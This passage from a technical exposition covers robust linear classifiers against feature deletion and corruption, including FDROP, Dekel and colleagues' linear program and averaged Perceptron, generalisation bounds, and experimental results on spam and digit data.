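Without the first test, the margin is now 0.909 and the loss has fallen to 0.091. The original Perceptron would have changed nothing, because the prediction was correct even with the first test hidden. An ordinary update on all the features would have increased the weight of the first test most, because its result was the largest. Leaving hidden features unchanged therefore shifts weight towards the features the classifier must rely on when the strongest one is missing.

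With equal values, the algorithm can find the worst set by sorting, but with unequal values it must solve the knapsack problem from the previous section, because the proof below requires the set that causes the largest loss. One could instead let the adversary hide a fraction of one feature, as in the relaxed linear program, and scale that feature's update accordingly. The same proof then applies to the relaxed loss, which is never lower than the true loss.

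### Why the average loss stays low

Theorem 4 of Dekel and colleagues compares the algorithm with any fixed classifier whose weights w* and bias b* lie between −C and C. If the absolute feature values of each example sum to at most 1, the algorithm's average loss over the m examples is at most

(average loss of the fixed classifier) + C·√(2(d + 1)/m).

The theorem makes no assumption about where the examples come from or in what order they arrive. Dekel and colleagues therefore suggest the algorithm as a starting point against adversaries who corrupt more features over time, although the theorem still compares the algorithm with a classifier that never changes.

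The proof tracks the squared distance between the algorithm's weights and bias and those of the fixed classifier. All the weights start at zero, so the distance is at most (d + 1)·C² at the beginning, and it can never become negative. Now consider an update. For the features that were visible, the algorithm and the fixed classifier face the same required margin. The difference between their losses is therefore at most the difference between their scores, times the label. Expanding the square shows that the update lowers the squared distance by at least

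2τ·(algorithm's loss − fixed classifier's loss) − 2τ².

The last term appears because each step has finite length. Clipping cannot increase the distance, because it moves each weight towards a range that contains the fixed classifier's weight. An example without loss causes no update, and the inequality holds for it trivially.

Adding up all m examples, the total decrease cannot exceed the initial distance. Dividing by 2τm gives

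(algorithm's average loss) − (fixed classifier's average loss) ≤ (d + 1)·C²/(2τm) + τ.

A small τ makes the first term large because the algorithm needs many steps to make progress, and a large τ makes the algorithm overshoot. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the step size above and an excess of 2τ. In the diagnosis example, the excess is 0.2.

### From many classifiers to one

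The Perceptron produces a new classifier after every update, and the last one may be a poor choice if an unusual example has just changed it. Dekel and colleagues use the average of the weights and biases that the algorithm had before each of the m examples. This step, from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2004), is called online-to-batch conversion.

Averaging works because the algorithm chose each classifier before it received the example used to test it. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, each test loss is an unbiased estimate of that classifier's expected loss on new data. The average of all m losses is therefore close to the average expected loss of the m classifiers. Because the loss is convex, the averaged classifier's expected loss is no higher than the average of their expected losses. The averaged classifier also satisfies the cap, since an average of numbers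 between −C and C lies in the same range.

Combining this with Theorem 4 gives Corollary 2. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the expected loss of the averaged classifier exceeds the lowest expected loss of any classifier within the cap by at most

(3C + V/P)·√(2(d + 1 + ln(2/δ))/m).

The loss is at least 1 whenever a permitted deletion can cause a mistake, so the expected loss is also an upper bound on the probability of such a mistake on new data.

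The excess shrinks as 1/√m but is large for problems of realistic size. Two MNIST digits have about 12,000 training images in total, which gives an excess of about 1.5 for equal values, N = 50, C = 1 and 95% confidence. A classifier with all its weights at zero has a loss of only 1.07, so the guarantee is uninformative here. A smaller C would shrink the excess, but the feature values of each image sum to at most 1, so without a bias no margin could then reach 1. The corollary shows that the method approaches the best capped classifier as the data grow, but it does not explain good results on a data set of this size.

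### Time, memory and ease of use

The methods compare as follows. Work is given up to constant factors and the cost of sorting.

| Method | Loss | Work | Memory beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle method | FDROP | md per step, up to a few hundred steps | d numbers per step taken |
| Stochastic gradient | FDROP | d per example, usually several passes | a few times d |
| Interior-point solver | Dekel and Shamir's | md² per step, about 100 steps | a multiple of md |
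| Averaged Perceptron | Dekel and Shamir's | d per example, one pass | a few times d |

Dekel and colleagues needed a server with 16 gigabytes of memory to run their interior-point solver on MNIST. The roughly 14,000 images of any two digits, including the test set, take up less than 100 megabytes at 8 bytes per pixel, so most of the memory was used for the optimization problem and the solver's working space. The Perceptron can read the images from disk one at a time, keeping only the current weights and a running total for the average in memory.

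The Perceptron is also much simpler to write, since the sorting, update and clipping take only a few lines of code. For these reasons, Dekel and colleagues consider it the more practical of their two algorithms, though the linear program seemed more accurate in their tests when features were deleted. The Perceptron has no equivalent of the bundle method's two bounds, so its user cannot tell how far the result is from the optimum.

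When there are few features, the interior-point solver is fast enough that there is little reason to accept an approximate answer. For 10,000 patients and 20 medical tests, one step takes about 10⁸ operations, or a tenth of a second at the speed assumed above, and solving the whole program takes about ten seconds.

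## Guarantees on new data, for deleted and for corrupted features

A low worst-case loss on the training set does not guarantee a low loss on new examples, because a classifier with many weights can fit chance patterns in a small sample. Globerson and Roweis did not address this problem. Dekel and colleagues proved a bound for deleted features and extended it to features that turn into random noise.

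### Damage as part of the loss

Standard generalisation theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. That assumption fails here because the training inputs are intact and the test inputs are damaged. The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues' book describes this as covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. An adversary who knows the label can change that probability too. If the adversary deletes "hurricane" only from spam, an email without that word becomes more likely to be spam.

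Treating the damage as part of the loss avoids this problem. For given weights, the intact example alone determines whether some permitted deletion can cause a mistake on it. Intact examples come from the same distribution in training and in use, so for a classifier chosen in advance, the share of vulnerable training examples is an unbiased estimate of the share among new ones. But training chooses the weights after seeing the data, so a useful bound has to hold for all permitted weights at once. The bound also covers only damage within the adversary's limit, not other changes such as a shift in the topics of legitimate email.

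### The γ-loss and the bound

Dekel and colleagues state their bound in terms of the *γ-loss*, which marks examples where a permitted deletion leaves too small a margin. For weights w and no bias,

ℓ_γ(w; x, y) = 1 if y·Σ_{j∈J} w_j·x_j < γ·V(J)/P for some set J that the adversary may leave intact, and 0 otherwise.

As in the linear program, V(J) is the total value of the surviving features, and P is the amount of that value guaranteed to survive. With γ = 0, the loss is 1 if the adversary can make the margin negative. With γ = 1, the loss is 1 exactly when the example has positive slack in the exponential-size program.

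The bound assumes that every feature lies between −1 and 1 and has a positive value v_j. Let L_κ be the share of training examples whose κ-loss is 1, for some κ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every classifier with weights between −C and C has a probability of a mistake under attack of at most

L_κ + √(2·L_κ·β/(m − 1)) + 2β/(m − 1),

where β = ln(m/δ) + Σ_j ln max(4PC/(κ·v_j), 1).

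The same expression with L_{γ+κ} in place of L_κ bounds the expected γ-loss on new examples. A sharper form uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probabilities, KL(q‖ε) = q·ln(q/ε) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)). The bound is then the largest ε for which KL(L_κ‖ε) is at most β/(m − 1). If L_κ = 0, the bound equals 1 − e^(−β/(m−1)).

The theorem applies to every classifier within the cap, regardless of how it was trained. An SVM or an FDROP classifier without a bias gets the same guarantee if its weights are small enough and its κ-loss on the training set is low. However, C, κ and the values v_j must not depend on the training data. Trying ten values of C weakens the guarantee only slightly, since dividing δ by ten adds only 2.3 to β. The feature values are a bigger problem. Dekel and colleagues computed them from the data in their main experiments, so the theorem does not strictly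 cover those classifiers.

### A small box of similar classifiers

The proof uses McAllester's 2003 version of the PAC-Bayesian theorem. The theorem bounds the gap between average loss on the training data and on new examples, for classifiers drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on that data. The bound is tighter when this distribution is closer to one fixed in advance.

Dekel and colleagues fix in advance the uniform distribution over the cube of all permitted weight vectors, which has sides of length 2C. After training, they take the uniform distribution over a small box around w. In this box, weight j can differ from w_j by up to κ·v_j/(2P) in either direction, as long as it stays within the cap.

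No feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, so moving the weights within the box changes the margin from any surviving set J by at most κ·V(J)/(2P), which is half the margin that the κ-loss requires. If an example has no κ-loss under w, it therefore has no κ/2-loss under any classifier in the box. By the same argument, if an example has no κ/2-loss under at least one classifier in the box, it has no 0-loss under w. Applying the PAC-Bayesian theorem to the κ/2-loss of the box thus connects the training κ-loss of w to its mistakes on new data.

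The complexity term β comes from the logarithm of the ratio of the cube's volume to the box's. For feature j, the cube has width 2C and the box has width κ·v_j/P, or half that if w_j is at the cap and half of the box would lie outside the cube. So the ratio of the widths is at most 4PC/(κ·v_j), unless the box covers the whole width of the cube. Multiplying the ratios for all features gives the volume ratio, and its logarithm is the sum in β.

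L∞ regularisation is convenient for this proof because a cap on each weight produces a cube, and the tolerance also applies to each weight separately. Limiting the L2 norm of w would produce a ball, and the volume ratio would no longer be a simple product. Dekel and colleagues see this as theoretical support for their choice of regularisation, but it does not show that L2-regularised classifiers generalise worse.

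### The bound in numbers

Suppose there are 100 features of value 1, the adversary may delete 20, C = 0.1, κ = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Then P = 80, and each feature adds ln 32 ≈ 3.47 to β. Since ln(m/δ) ≈ 12.2, β ≈ 359. If no training example has any κ-loss, the probability of a mistake under attack is at most 2·359/9,999, or about 7.2%. The sharper form of the bound gives 3.5%.

The logarithm of 32 corresponds to five bits, so the bound treats the classifier roughly as a list of 100 five-bit numbers, which is little information compared with 10,000 examples.

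Training rarely brings the κ-loss to zero, and the linear program minimises the average slack instead. If κ is below 1, an example with κ-loss misses its required margin by more than (1 − κ)·V(J)/P for some J, so its slack is more than 1 − κ. The share of such examples is therefore at most the average slack divided by 1 − κ. With an average slack of 0.02 and κ = ½, at most 4% of the training examples have κ-loss. Halving κ raises β to 428, and the bound becomes about 18%.

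Unequal feature values also weaken the guarantee. If half of the 100 features have value 1.9 and the other half 0.1, the total value is unchanged, but β rises from 359 to 442. β rises because a low-value feature adds little to the required margin, so its weight must be specified more precisely.

The next table shows the effect of adding features while m stays at 10,000. The adversary can always delete a fifth of the features, and C is 10/d, so each feature still adds ln 32 to β. All entries are for zero κ-loss in training.

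| Features d | β | Simpler bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 359 | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 3,478 | 70% | 29% |
| 2,000 | 6,944 | above 100% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 17,341 | above 100% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 34,670 | above 100% | 97% |

At 2,000 features, the guarantee is already no better than a coin toss. Changing C or κ cannot fix this. When the features have equal values, an example without κ-loss must have an intact margin of at least κ·d/P, but weights within the cap allow a margin of at most C·d. So κ can be at most PC, and each feature adds at least ln 4 to β. With as many features as examples, even the sharper bound is therefore at least 75%.

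For two MNIST digits, with about 12,000 images, 784 pixels of equal value, N = 50 and C = 0.01, the sharper bound is about 20% if no training image has positive slack. This condition is unlikely to hold, because each image would need at least 150 non-zero pixels that favour its label. For the spam data, which has far more features than emails, the bound is practically 100%. The theorem gives useful guarantees for moderate numbers of features but cannot explain good results on these data sets. The Perceptron's guarantee, from the previous section, also shrinks too slowly to be useful at the size of MNIST.

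### Features replaced by random noise

A broken sensor may return random values instead of zero. Theorem 3 of Dekel and colleagues covers an adversary who picks up to N features of value 1 and replaces each with zero-mean noise between −1 and 1. The original features lie in the same range, and there is no bias. If γ is at least C·√(2N·ln(1/ε)), then

probability of a mistake under corruption ≤ E[ℓ_γ(w; x, y)] + ε.

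The adversary chooses which features to corrupt but not the values that replace them. The margin is then the intact features' contributions plus the noise. If an example has no γ-loss, the intact features contribute at least γ, because V(J) is never below P. The prediction can therefore be wrong only if the noise lowers the margin by γ or more.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this. For a sum of N independent zero-mean terms, each between −C and C, the probability of a value of −γ or lower is at most

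exp(−γ²/(2N·C²)).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for γ gives the margin in the theorem. This margin grows with √N rather than N because independent errors partly cancel.

With N = 20, C = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the required γ is about 1.36. Noise that always took its most harmful value could lower the margin by 2. A classifier with no slack is guaranteed a margin of only 1 from the surviving features. The formula gives ε = 0.08 for that margin, so keeping ε at 0.01 requires larger margins in training. If no training example in the earlier example with 100 features has any loss at the level γ + κ = 2.36, the bound for a new example under corruption is about 7.2% + 1% = 8.2%.

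Independence of the noise terms is essential, although the theorem does not state it as a condition. A contaminated blood sample may distort many test results in the same direction. If all 20 noise terms share one random sign and have size 1, and the 20 weights are all 0.1, the noise lowers the margin by 2 half of the time. The zero-mean assumption matters too. A sensor stuck at 0.5 shifts the score by half of its weight every time, and 20 such shifts can add up to 1.

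### When corruption is no harder than deletion

Dekel and colleagues conclude that, with enough features and reasonable redundancy, their approach withstands random corruption as well as it withstands deletion. They fix the share r of corrupted features and let the number of features d grow. The contributions of the surviving features then grow as d, while the noise grows only as √d. They add that this holds for r arbitrarily close to 1.

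The number of features needed depends strongly on r. Suppose the surviving features contribute a fifth of the cap C on average, even after the adversary has chosen its features. Their total is 0.2·C·(1 − r)·d, and the noise exceeds C·√(2rd·ln(1/ε)) with probability at most ε. Setting these two expressions equal with ε = 0.01 gives the number of features d at which Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a correct prediction with 99% probability.

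| Share of features corrupted | Features needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 72 |
| 50% | about 460 |
| 80% | about 4,600 |
| 90% | about 20,700 |

Under deletion, the same classifier needs no minimum number of features, because any positive total gives the right prediction. Halving the average contribution, from a fifth of the cap to a tenth, would make every number in the table four times as large.

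The assumption about the surviving features also becomes less realistic as r approaches 1. If a fifth of the features contribute nothing on some example, an adversary who may corrupt 80% can replace all the others, leaving only noise. The claim therefore requires nearly every feature to be informative on nearly every example. Digit images with blank backgrounds do not meet this condition, nor do emails, which contain only a small part of the vocabulary. Within these limits the claim is sound, but it applies only to very large d. On a breast-cancer data set with only ten features, Dekel and colleagues found no significant difference between their methods and an SVM under corruption.

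### Replacement values chosen by the adversary

A more powerful adversary chooses the replacement values as well. Suppose it may change up to K features to any value between −B and B. The most harmful value for feature j is B or −B, whichever makes its contribution equal to −B·|w_j|. The margin therefore falls by

y·w_j·x_j + B·|w_j|.

These drops still add together, so the adversary again does best by taking the K largest. The example below uses the same five contributions as the section on deletion and assumes a label of +1, no bias and B = 1.

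| Feature | Weight | Value | Contribution | Drop from corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The adversary now chooses feature 2 over feature 1 because, with its larger weight, changing it can lower the margin more. Changing feature 2 alone lowers the margin from 2.5 to −0.2 and causes a mistake, whereas an adversary limited to deletions needed three to do so. With K = 2, the margin falls to −2.6 and the hinge loss is 3.6, compared with 0.6 for two deletions.

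The worst-case loss remains convex, since each drop is a convex function of the weights and so is the largest sum of K drops. The dual from FDROP also carries over. With u_ij for the multipliers and a new variable a_j for the size of each weight, the constraints on the adversary's gain become

- z_i + u_ij ≥ y_i·w_j·x_ij + B·a_j
- a_j ≥ w_j and a_j ≥ −w_j
- z_i ≥ 0 and u_ij ≥ 0

The program is still quadratic and gains only d variables and 2d constraints. If the original features also lie between −B and B, no drop is negative, so an adversary who must change exactly K features does as much harm as one who may change up to K.

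For words that are either present or absent, the permitted range is 0 to 1, and the adversary can add words as well as remove them. This covers the spammer described by Dalvi and colleagues, provided the number of changes stays within a limit. Adding an absent word with negative weight w_j lowers a spam email's margin by |w_j|. In the first section's spam filter, adding "meeting" to the spam email lowers classifier B's margin by 1.5, the same as deleting either suspicious word, so its worst-case loss is still 0.5. The optimization program for text becomes larger, because adding absent words can now lower the margin, so these words need their own variables.

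The box argument also works for this adversary. Suppose all original and replacement values lie between −1 and 1, and let L_κ be the share of training examples on which the adversary can push the margin below κ. Moving every weight by at most κ/(2d) changes the margin on any input in this range by at most κ/2. Each feature then adds ln(4dC/κ) to β instead of ln(4PC/(κ·v_j)). With the earlier numbers, β rises from 359 to 381 and the simpler bound rises from 7.2% to 7.6%.

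The number of examples needed thus hardly changes, but achieving a low training loss becomes much harder. With C = 0.1 and K = 20, an intact margin of 3 ensures a margin of 1 after deletion, while adversarially chosen corruption can require an intact margin of 5. The required margin grows with B, and if B is unlimited, a single corrupted feature with a non-zero weight can decide the prediction.

### Scaling features up or down

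The same dual works for the adversary of Teo and colleagues, who multiplies up to K features by factors between l and u. For a margin contribution c_j, the largest drop is

max((1 − l)·c_j, −(u − 1)·c_j).

Both expressions are linear in the weights, so the dual has one constraint for each: z_i + u_ij ≥ (1 − l)·c_ij and z_i + u_ij ≥ −(u − 1)·c_ij.

The box argument also extends to scaling, but inflated features can fall outside the range from −1 to 1. With K = 10 and u = 8, the absolute feature values can add up to d + 7K = 170 instead of 100. The boxes must therefore be smaller, which raises the simpler bound in the running example to 8.7%.

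Teo and colleagues tested the scaling adversary on three test subsets of the spam data. Average accuracy was 74.75% with the ordinary hinge loss, 81.73% with FDROP and 83.71% with scaling. They report significance tests comparing each robust method with the ordinary hinge loss, but none comparing the two robust methods. The bounds above don't explain these gains, because the test emails came from different inboxes and no adversary had altered them within a known limit.

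### Newer bounds

More recent work drops the margin assumptions. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, study an adversary who may change K features to any values at all. They use *truncated* linear classifiers, which discard the K largest and K smallest values of w_j·x_j before adding up the rest. If training minimises the number of examples on which the adversary can cause a mistake, the error under attack exceeds that of the best truncated classifier by at most

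c·√(d·ln(e·m·Q/d)/m) + 5·√(2·ln(8/δ)/m),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here c is an unspecified constant and Q is the number of ways to choose 2K of the d features plus the number of pairs of features.

The proof reconstructs the truncated prediction from ordinary linear predictions. Comparing each pair of contributions gives their order, which determines which features remain after truncation. The prediction is the sign of the sum over those features. Q is the total number of comparisons and sums this might require. Known limits on how many ways linear classifiers can label a set of points complete the proof.

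The bound holds for any distribution, without any cap on the weights or features, but it is small only with a lot of data. With d = 100, K = 20, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 0.84·c and 0.16. If c were 1, lowering the first term to 0.1 would take about 750,000 examples.

Two papers from 2026 show that, in principle, an adversary need not raise the required number of examples by more than a constant factor. They measure the complexity of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers without a bias have VC dimension d. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) considers any known set of permitted changes and assumes that some classifier in the class withstands them all. Reaching an error rate of ε under attack then requires a number of examples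 proportional to d/ε, apart from a term for the confidence level.

Montasser compares this with an earlier bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, which applies when each input has at most k damaged versions. The earlier bound is proportional to d·ln(k)/ε, up to further logarithmic factors. Deleting up to 20 of 100 features gives about 7×10²⁰ versions, so ln(k) is about 48. Montasser's result removes the ln(k) factor by using many classifiers instead of one. The algorithm repeatedly draws random samples from the training set, trains a robust classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote. For linear classifiers, the number of classifiers needed grows in proportion to d.

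This algorithm is practical for deletion when some linear classifier without a bias withstands every permitted deletion on the training set. Multiplying that classifier's weights by a large enough number brings every margin after deletion to at least 1, so a linear program with FDROP's constraints and all losses set to zero finds one. If no such classifier exists, minimising the number of vulnerable examples is hard, and the theorem does not cover using the hinge loss instead. The majority vote is also no longer a linear classifier.

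In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently proved the same rate with a vote over classifiers trained on random halves of the data. When no classifier is perfect, their method needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε². Both rates match the known lower limits for learning without an adversary. Their proof shows that when the algorithm trains on all but one of m examples and then faces an attack on the one left out, at most 60d of the m possible choices of left-out example lead to a mistake. For d = 100 and m = 10,000, this guarantees only that the expected error is at most 60%. The older bound of 7.2% is lower because it assumes large margins on the training set.

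None of these results guarantees that a robust classifier exists for a given problem. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for one to exist when an attacker may change a few features by any amount. Its theory concerns data distributions that place high probability in small regions of the input space.

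## What the experiments showed

The error bounds in the previous section are too loose to explain good results on digit images or large spam collections, so the support for worst-case training on such data comes from experiments. Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP with a linear SVM on small training sets. The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues repeats two of these tests and adds a large one on spam. Dekel and colleagues compared their linear program and their averaged Perceptron with an SVM and FDROP. In all these tests, the SVM was trained on intact examples, with no allowance for deleted or corrupted features.

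### Removing the most informative feature

The simplest tests removed a feature that any ordinary learner would rely on. Globerson and Roweis generated examples with 20 features and drew each label at random, with a probability that depended on a weighted sum of the features. Feature 1 had a weight of 5, and the other 19 each had a weight of −2. In the test examples, they set feature 1 to zero with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. They trained FDROP with K = 1.

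The SVM's error rate rose as feature 1 went missing more often, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. Both rates were between about 20% and 30%. FDROP could keep its error rate steady because the other features carried most of the information. If all 20 features vary equally and independently, feature 1 accounts for only about a quarter (25/101) of the variance of the weighted sum.

This test suits FDROP very well. On every training example with x_1 = 1 and a positive label, its adversary deleted feature 1, so the classifier was trained on the same failure it faced in the test. The flat error rate also means that FDROP gained little from feature 1 when it was present. An SVM trained without feature 1 would have had a perfectly flat error rate too, but its designer would have needed to know which feature was going to fail, whereas a designer using FDROP needed to know only that one would.

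The test by Dekel and colleagues with two copies of the label, described earlier, has a similar design. With both copies missing, the linear program's error rate was 22%, against 47.7% for the SVM, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.4 points over 100 repetitions. The noise limit was exactly enough to delete both copies, so the result shows that the method works when its user knows how much can be deleted.

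### Digits and email with random deletions

FDROP's tests on real data had the following designs.

| Data | Features | Training examples | Tuning examples | Test examples | Features deleted in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each of 12 digit pairs | 784 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 0 to 150 |
| SpamBase | 57 | 50 | 200 | 300 | 0 to 50 |
| Personal mailbox | 185 | 50 | 200 | 300 | 0 to 50 |
| ECML 2006 spam task | 206,908 | 4,000 | 6,500 | 7,500 | none |

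For the digits, Globerson and Roweis kept only the 12 of 45 possible pairs on which an SVM's error rate exceeded 5%, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5. They trained on only 50 images of each digit because most learning methods overfit when training sets are small, and they repeated the experiment with 20 random subsets of the data. Error rates rose for both methods as more pixels disappeared, but FDROP's rose less.

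The pixels were deleted at random, so the experiment did not test FDROP against the adversary it trains for. Globerson and Roweis do not say whether they chose the deleted features from all features or only from the non-zero ones. Their results on the personal mailbox suggest the latter. After about 20 deletions, both methods had the same error rate as a classifier that always guesses the more common class. Deleting 20 of the 185 terms at random would remove only about 11% of the words in an email, which probably would not raise the error rate that much. Deleting 20 words that occur in the email could leave it empty, and a linear classifier gives every empty email the same label, determined by the sign of its bias. In 2008, Dekel and colleagues described the same protocol as deleting non-zero features uniformly at random.

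On this reading, 150 deletions, at the upper end of the digit test, would leave many MNIST digits blank, because they have fewer than 150 non-zero pixels. No training method could have told those digits apart. The comparison is most informative in the middle of the range, where a good share of the non-zero pixels remains.

On the personal mailbox, FDROP did better than the SVM with up to about 20 features deleted. On SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, it did better even with none deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the emails may have changed over time, or that the SVM may have overfitted its 50 training emails. If they drew the training and test emails at random from the same collection, as they did with the digits, a change over time would affect both sets equally. Overfitting would then be the more likely explanation, and FDROP's advantage on intact email would come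 from better regularisation.

### Choosing K

FDROP's user has to choose K, and how Globerson and Roweis chose it affects how to interpret their digit results. For each digit pair and number of deletions, they damaged the 200 tuning images in the same way as the test images and picked the K with the lowest error on them. They tuned the SVM's parameter C on the same damaged images, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

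However, tuning on damaged images reintroduces assumptions about how features fail, and the original argument for worst-case training was that it requires none. To damage the images realistically, one has to know roughly how many pixels will fail and in what pattern, which a real user may not know.

The best K was far smaller than the number of deleted pixels. Its average increased with the number of deletions but stayed between about 10 and 20. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 deletions, the error rate fell until K reached 25. Globerson and Roweis point out that K need not be close to the number of deletions, because random deletions do less harm than deliberately chosen ones.

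Suppose, for example, that 20 pixels of an image contribute 0.1 each to the margin and another 80 contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 2.8. Deleting half of them at random lowers the margin by 1.4 on average, but an adversary can do the same damage by deleting only 14. Training with K = 50 would prepare the classifier for a drop of 2.3 in the margin, which is too pessimistic for random faults. With K = 150, the adversary could delete every pixel that favours the correct label in many digits.

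A K of 10 to 20 is thus a sensible choice for random damage, but a classifier trained with K = 20 has no guarantee against 150 deletions, whether random or deliberately chosen. In these experiments K controlled how evenly the classifier spread the evidence across features, much as C controls the strength of the penalty on the weights. The results support FDROP as a regulariser suited to missing features, but they provide little evidence about its minimax guarantee, which the digit experiments did not test.

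FDROP also had one more parameter to tune than the SVM, K. FDROP with K = 0 is an SVM, so the best FDROP classifier cannot do worse than the best SVM on the tuning images, provided the search covers the same values of C. Tuning K let FDROP adapt to each damage level in a way the SVM could not, but this does not bias the test results, which come from other images. The tuning set was large, with twice as many images as the training set, and four times as many examples in the spam tests. But an error rate of 15% measured on 200 images still has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the best K for a single pair is uncertain, and the averages over pairs and repetitions are more reliable.

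The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues acknowledges that the adversary may be too strong for some problems. FDROP can do worse than an SVM if features never fail or if the training set is large enough. To address this, the chapter recommends including K = 0 among the candidates and choosing K on validation data. That works only if the validation data resemble the later inputs. A validation set of intact examples would often favour a K too small for later failures.

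### Spam from other inboxes

The best practical support for FDROP comes from an experiment that used test emails without artificially deleting or corrupting their features. The organisers of a competition at the 2006 ECML conference supplied 4,000 labelled emails from one inbox and 7,500 test emails from three others. The experiment, reported in the chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, recorded only whether each word occurred in an email and scaled each email's feature vector to length 1.

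| Method | K | C | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0 | 1.25 | 77.20% | 90.02% |
| FDROP | 14 | 1.25 | 86.63% | 94.03% |

The SVM misclassified about 1,710 emails and FDROP about 1,003. FDROP also had a larger area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen spam email gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. This measure does not depend on the threshold used to separate the two classes, so the improvement shows that FDROP ranked the emails better and did not only benefit from a better threshold.

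This task is difficult because the inbox changes between training and testing. In *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector*, Pfahringer describes a successful entry to the competition and reports how standard methods did on the tuning data. An SVM had an error rate of 0.95% in cross-validation, where the training and test emails came from the same inbox, but 20.56% on 2,500 emails from another inbox. The error rate of naive Bayes rose from about 3% to 51%, no better than guessing.

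Pfahringer suggests that the classifier may have concentrated on a subset of words that worked well for one inbox and not for the other. FDROP is meant to prevent this. His own remedy was to train a new classifier for each incoming email, using only the features that occurred in it. Such a classifier cannot depend on absent words, but the procedure took about 90 minutes per mailbox on a 2005 personal computer. FDROP trains only once and does not need to see the new emails first.

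According to Pfahringer, the emails contained between a dozen and about 2,000 different features, with most in the low hundreds. An adversary with K = 14 can therefore delete only a small share of the features in a typical email, although it could delete every feature in the shortest ones. This small budget still made a large difference. The result does not show that missing words were the whole problem, because inboxes also differ in other ways, such as new words and old words with a new meaning.

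With 7,500 test emails, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 9.4 points on these three inboxes. But three is a small sample of the inboxes a filter might be used on, and the chapter gives no separate figures for them. The tuning data again resembled the test data. Teo and colleagues describe them as 4,000 training emails and 2,500 test emails, and the SVM's poor result on those 2,500 shows that the tuning data contained a similar change of inbox. A user with email from only one inbox would have had much less guidance in choosing K.

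The experiment by Teo and colleagues, reported in the previous section, offers some confirmation. It used the same emails with different preprocessing, and FDROP outperformed the ordinary hinge loss by about 7 points. The size of the gain thus depends on how one represents the emails, but FDROP did better both times.

### Tests against a greedy adversary

Dekel and colleagues tested their methods against an adversary who knows the weights. For each test example, the adversary ranks the features by margin contribution per unit of value, y·w_j·x_j/v_j, then goes down the list and removes every feature that has a positive contribution and still fits within the limit N. In the corruption tests, the adversary replaces each removed feature with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as the original feature.

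This greedy procedure finds the most harmful set of deletions when all features are assigned equal values, but it may not when the values differ. In the earlier knapsack example, the greedy adversary deletes feature A first and then cannot delete B without exceeding its limit, so it lowers the margin by 0.6, when deleting B alone would have lowered it by 1.2. The measured error rates are therefore lower bounds on what a perfect adversary could cause. The gap is probably small for images, where the adversary can use nearly all of its limit because there are hundreds of features, and larger for a data set with ten features.

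A second synthetic test examined redundancy. Dekel and colleagues took 200 points in three dimensions that a plane separates with a margin, and turned each point into 40 features by random linear combinations. Any three features would have been enough to separate the classes. They then added noise that grew from the first feature to the last, so the earlier features were more reliable. The linear program was considerably more robust than the SVM, which had put much of its weight on a few good features. The linear program did about as well as FDROP under deletion and better under corruption.

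The main experiments used four public data sets, with ten random splits into training and test data. For the two data sets of digits, the results are averages over all 45 pairs of digits. The last two columns compare the linear program and the averaged Perceptron with the SVM and with FDROP.

| Data | Examples | Features | Under deletion | Under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 10 | better than the SVM, level with FDROP | no significant difference |
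| SpamBase | 4,601 | 57 | better than the SVM, level with FDROP | better than the SVM, level with FDROP |
| USPS digits | 9,298 | 256 | better than both | better than both |
| MNIST digits | 70,000 | 784 | better than both | better than both |

All the robust methods beat the SVM under deletion on every data set, which is good evidence that preparing for deletion helps against this kind of adversary. Dekel and colleagues claim a significant improvement over the SVM under corruption too, except on the breast-cancer data, and they attribute that exception to the small number of features. Of their two methods, the linear program seemed more accurate under deletion and the Perceptron under corruption.

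### Why the digits favoured the newer methods

Dekel and colleagues attribute the pattern in the table to redundancy. Images have many features that carry similar information, so a method that spreads weight across many features can gain more on them. With ten medical measurements or 57 email features, FDROP already uses most of the available redundancy.

The feature values are another possible explanation. On the digits, the values v_j were very unequal. They determined how much the adversary could change, and both new methods used them during training. FDROP only counts features, so no choice of K describes an adversary for whom some pixels use up far more of the limit than others. On SpamBase, Dekel and colleagues found that most features were about equally important, and that using their computed values made no difference compared with setting them all to 1. FDROP's model of the adversary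 was therefore nearly correct on SpamBase, and the methods performed equally well.

The synthetic test with 40 features favours this second explanation for deletion. Redundancy was very high by design, the description mentions no unequal feature values, and the linear program only matched FDROP. However, one test with 200 points cannot settle the question, and the linear program had an advantage under corruption. Giving FDROP the same feature values as the linear program would have separated the two explanations, but no experiment did this. The comparison on digits therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from the cap on the weights and how much from knowing the adversary's feature values.

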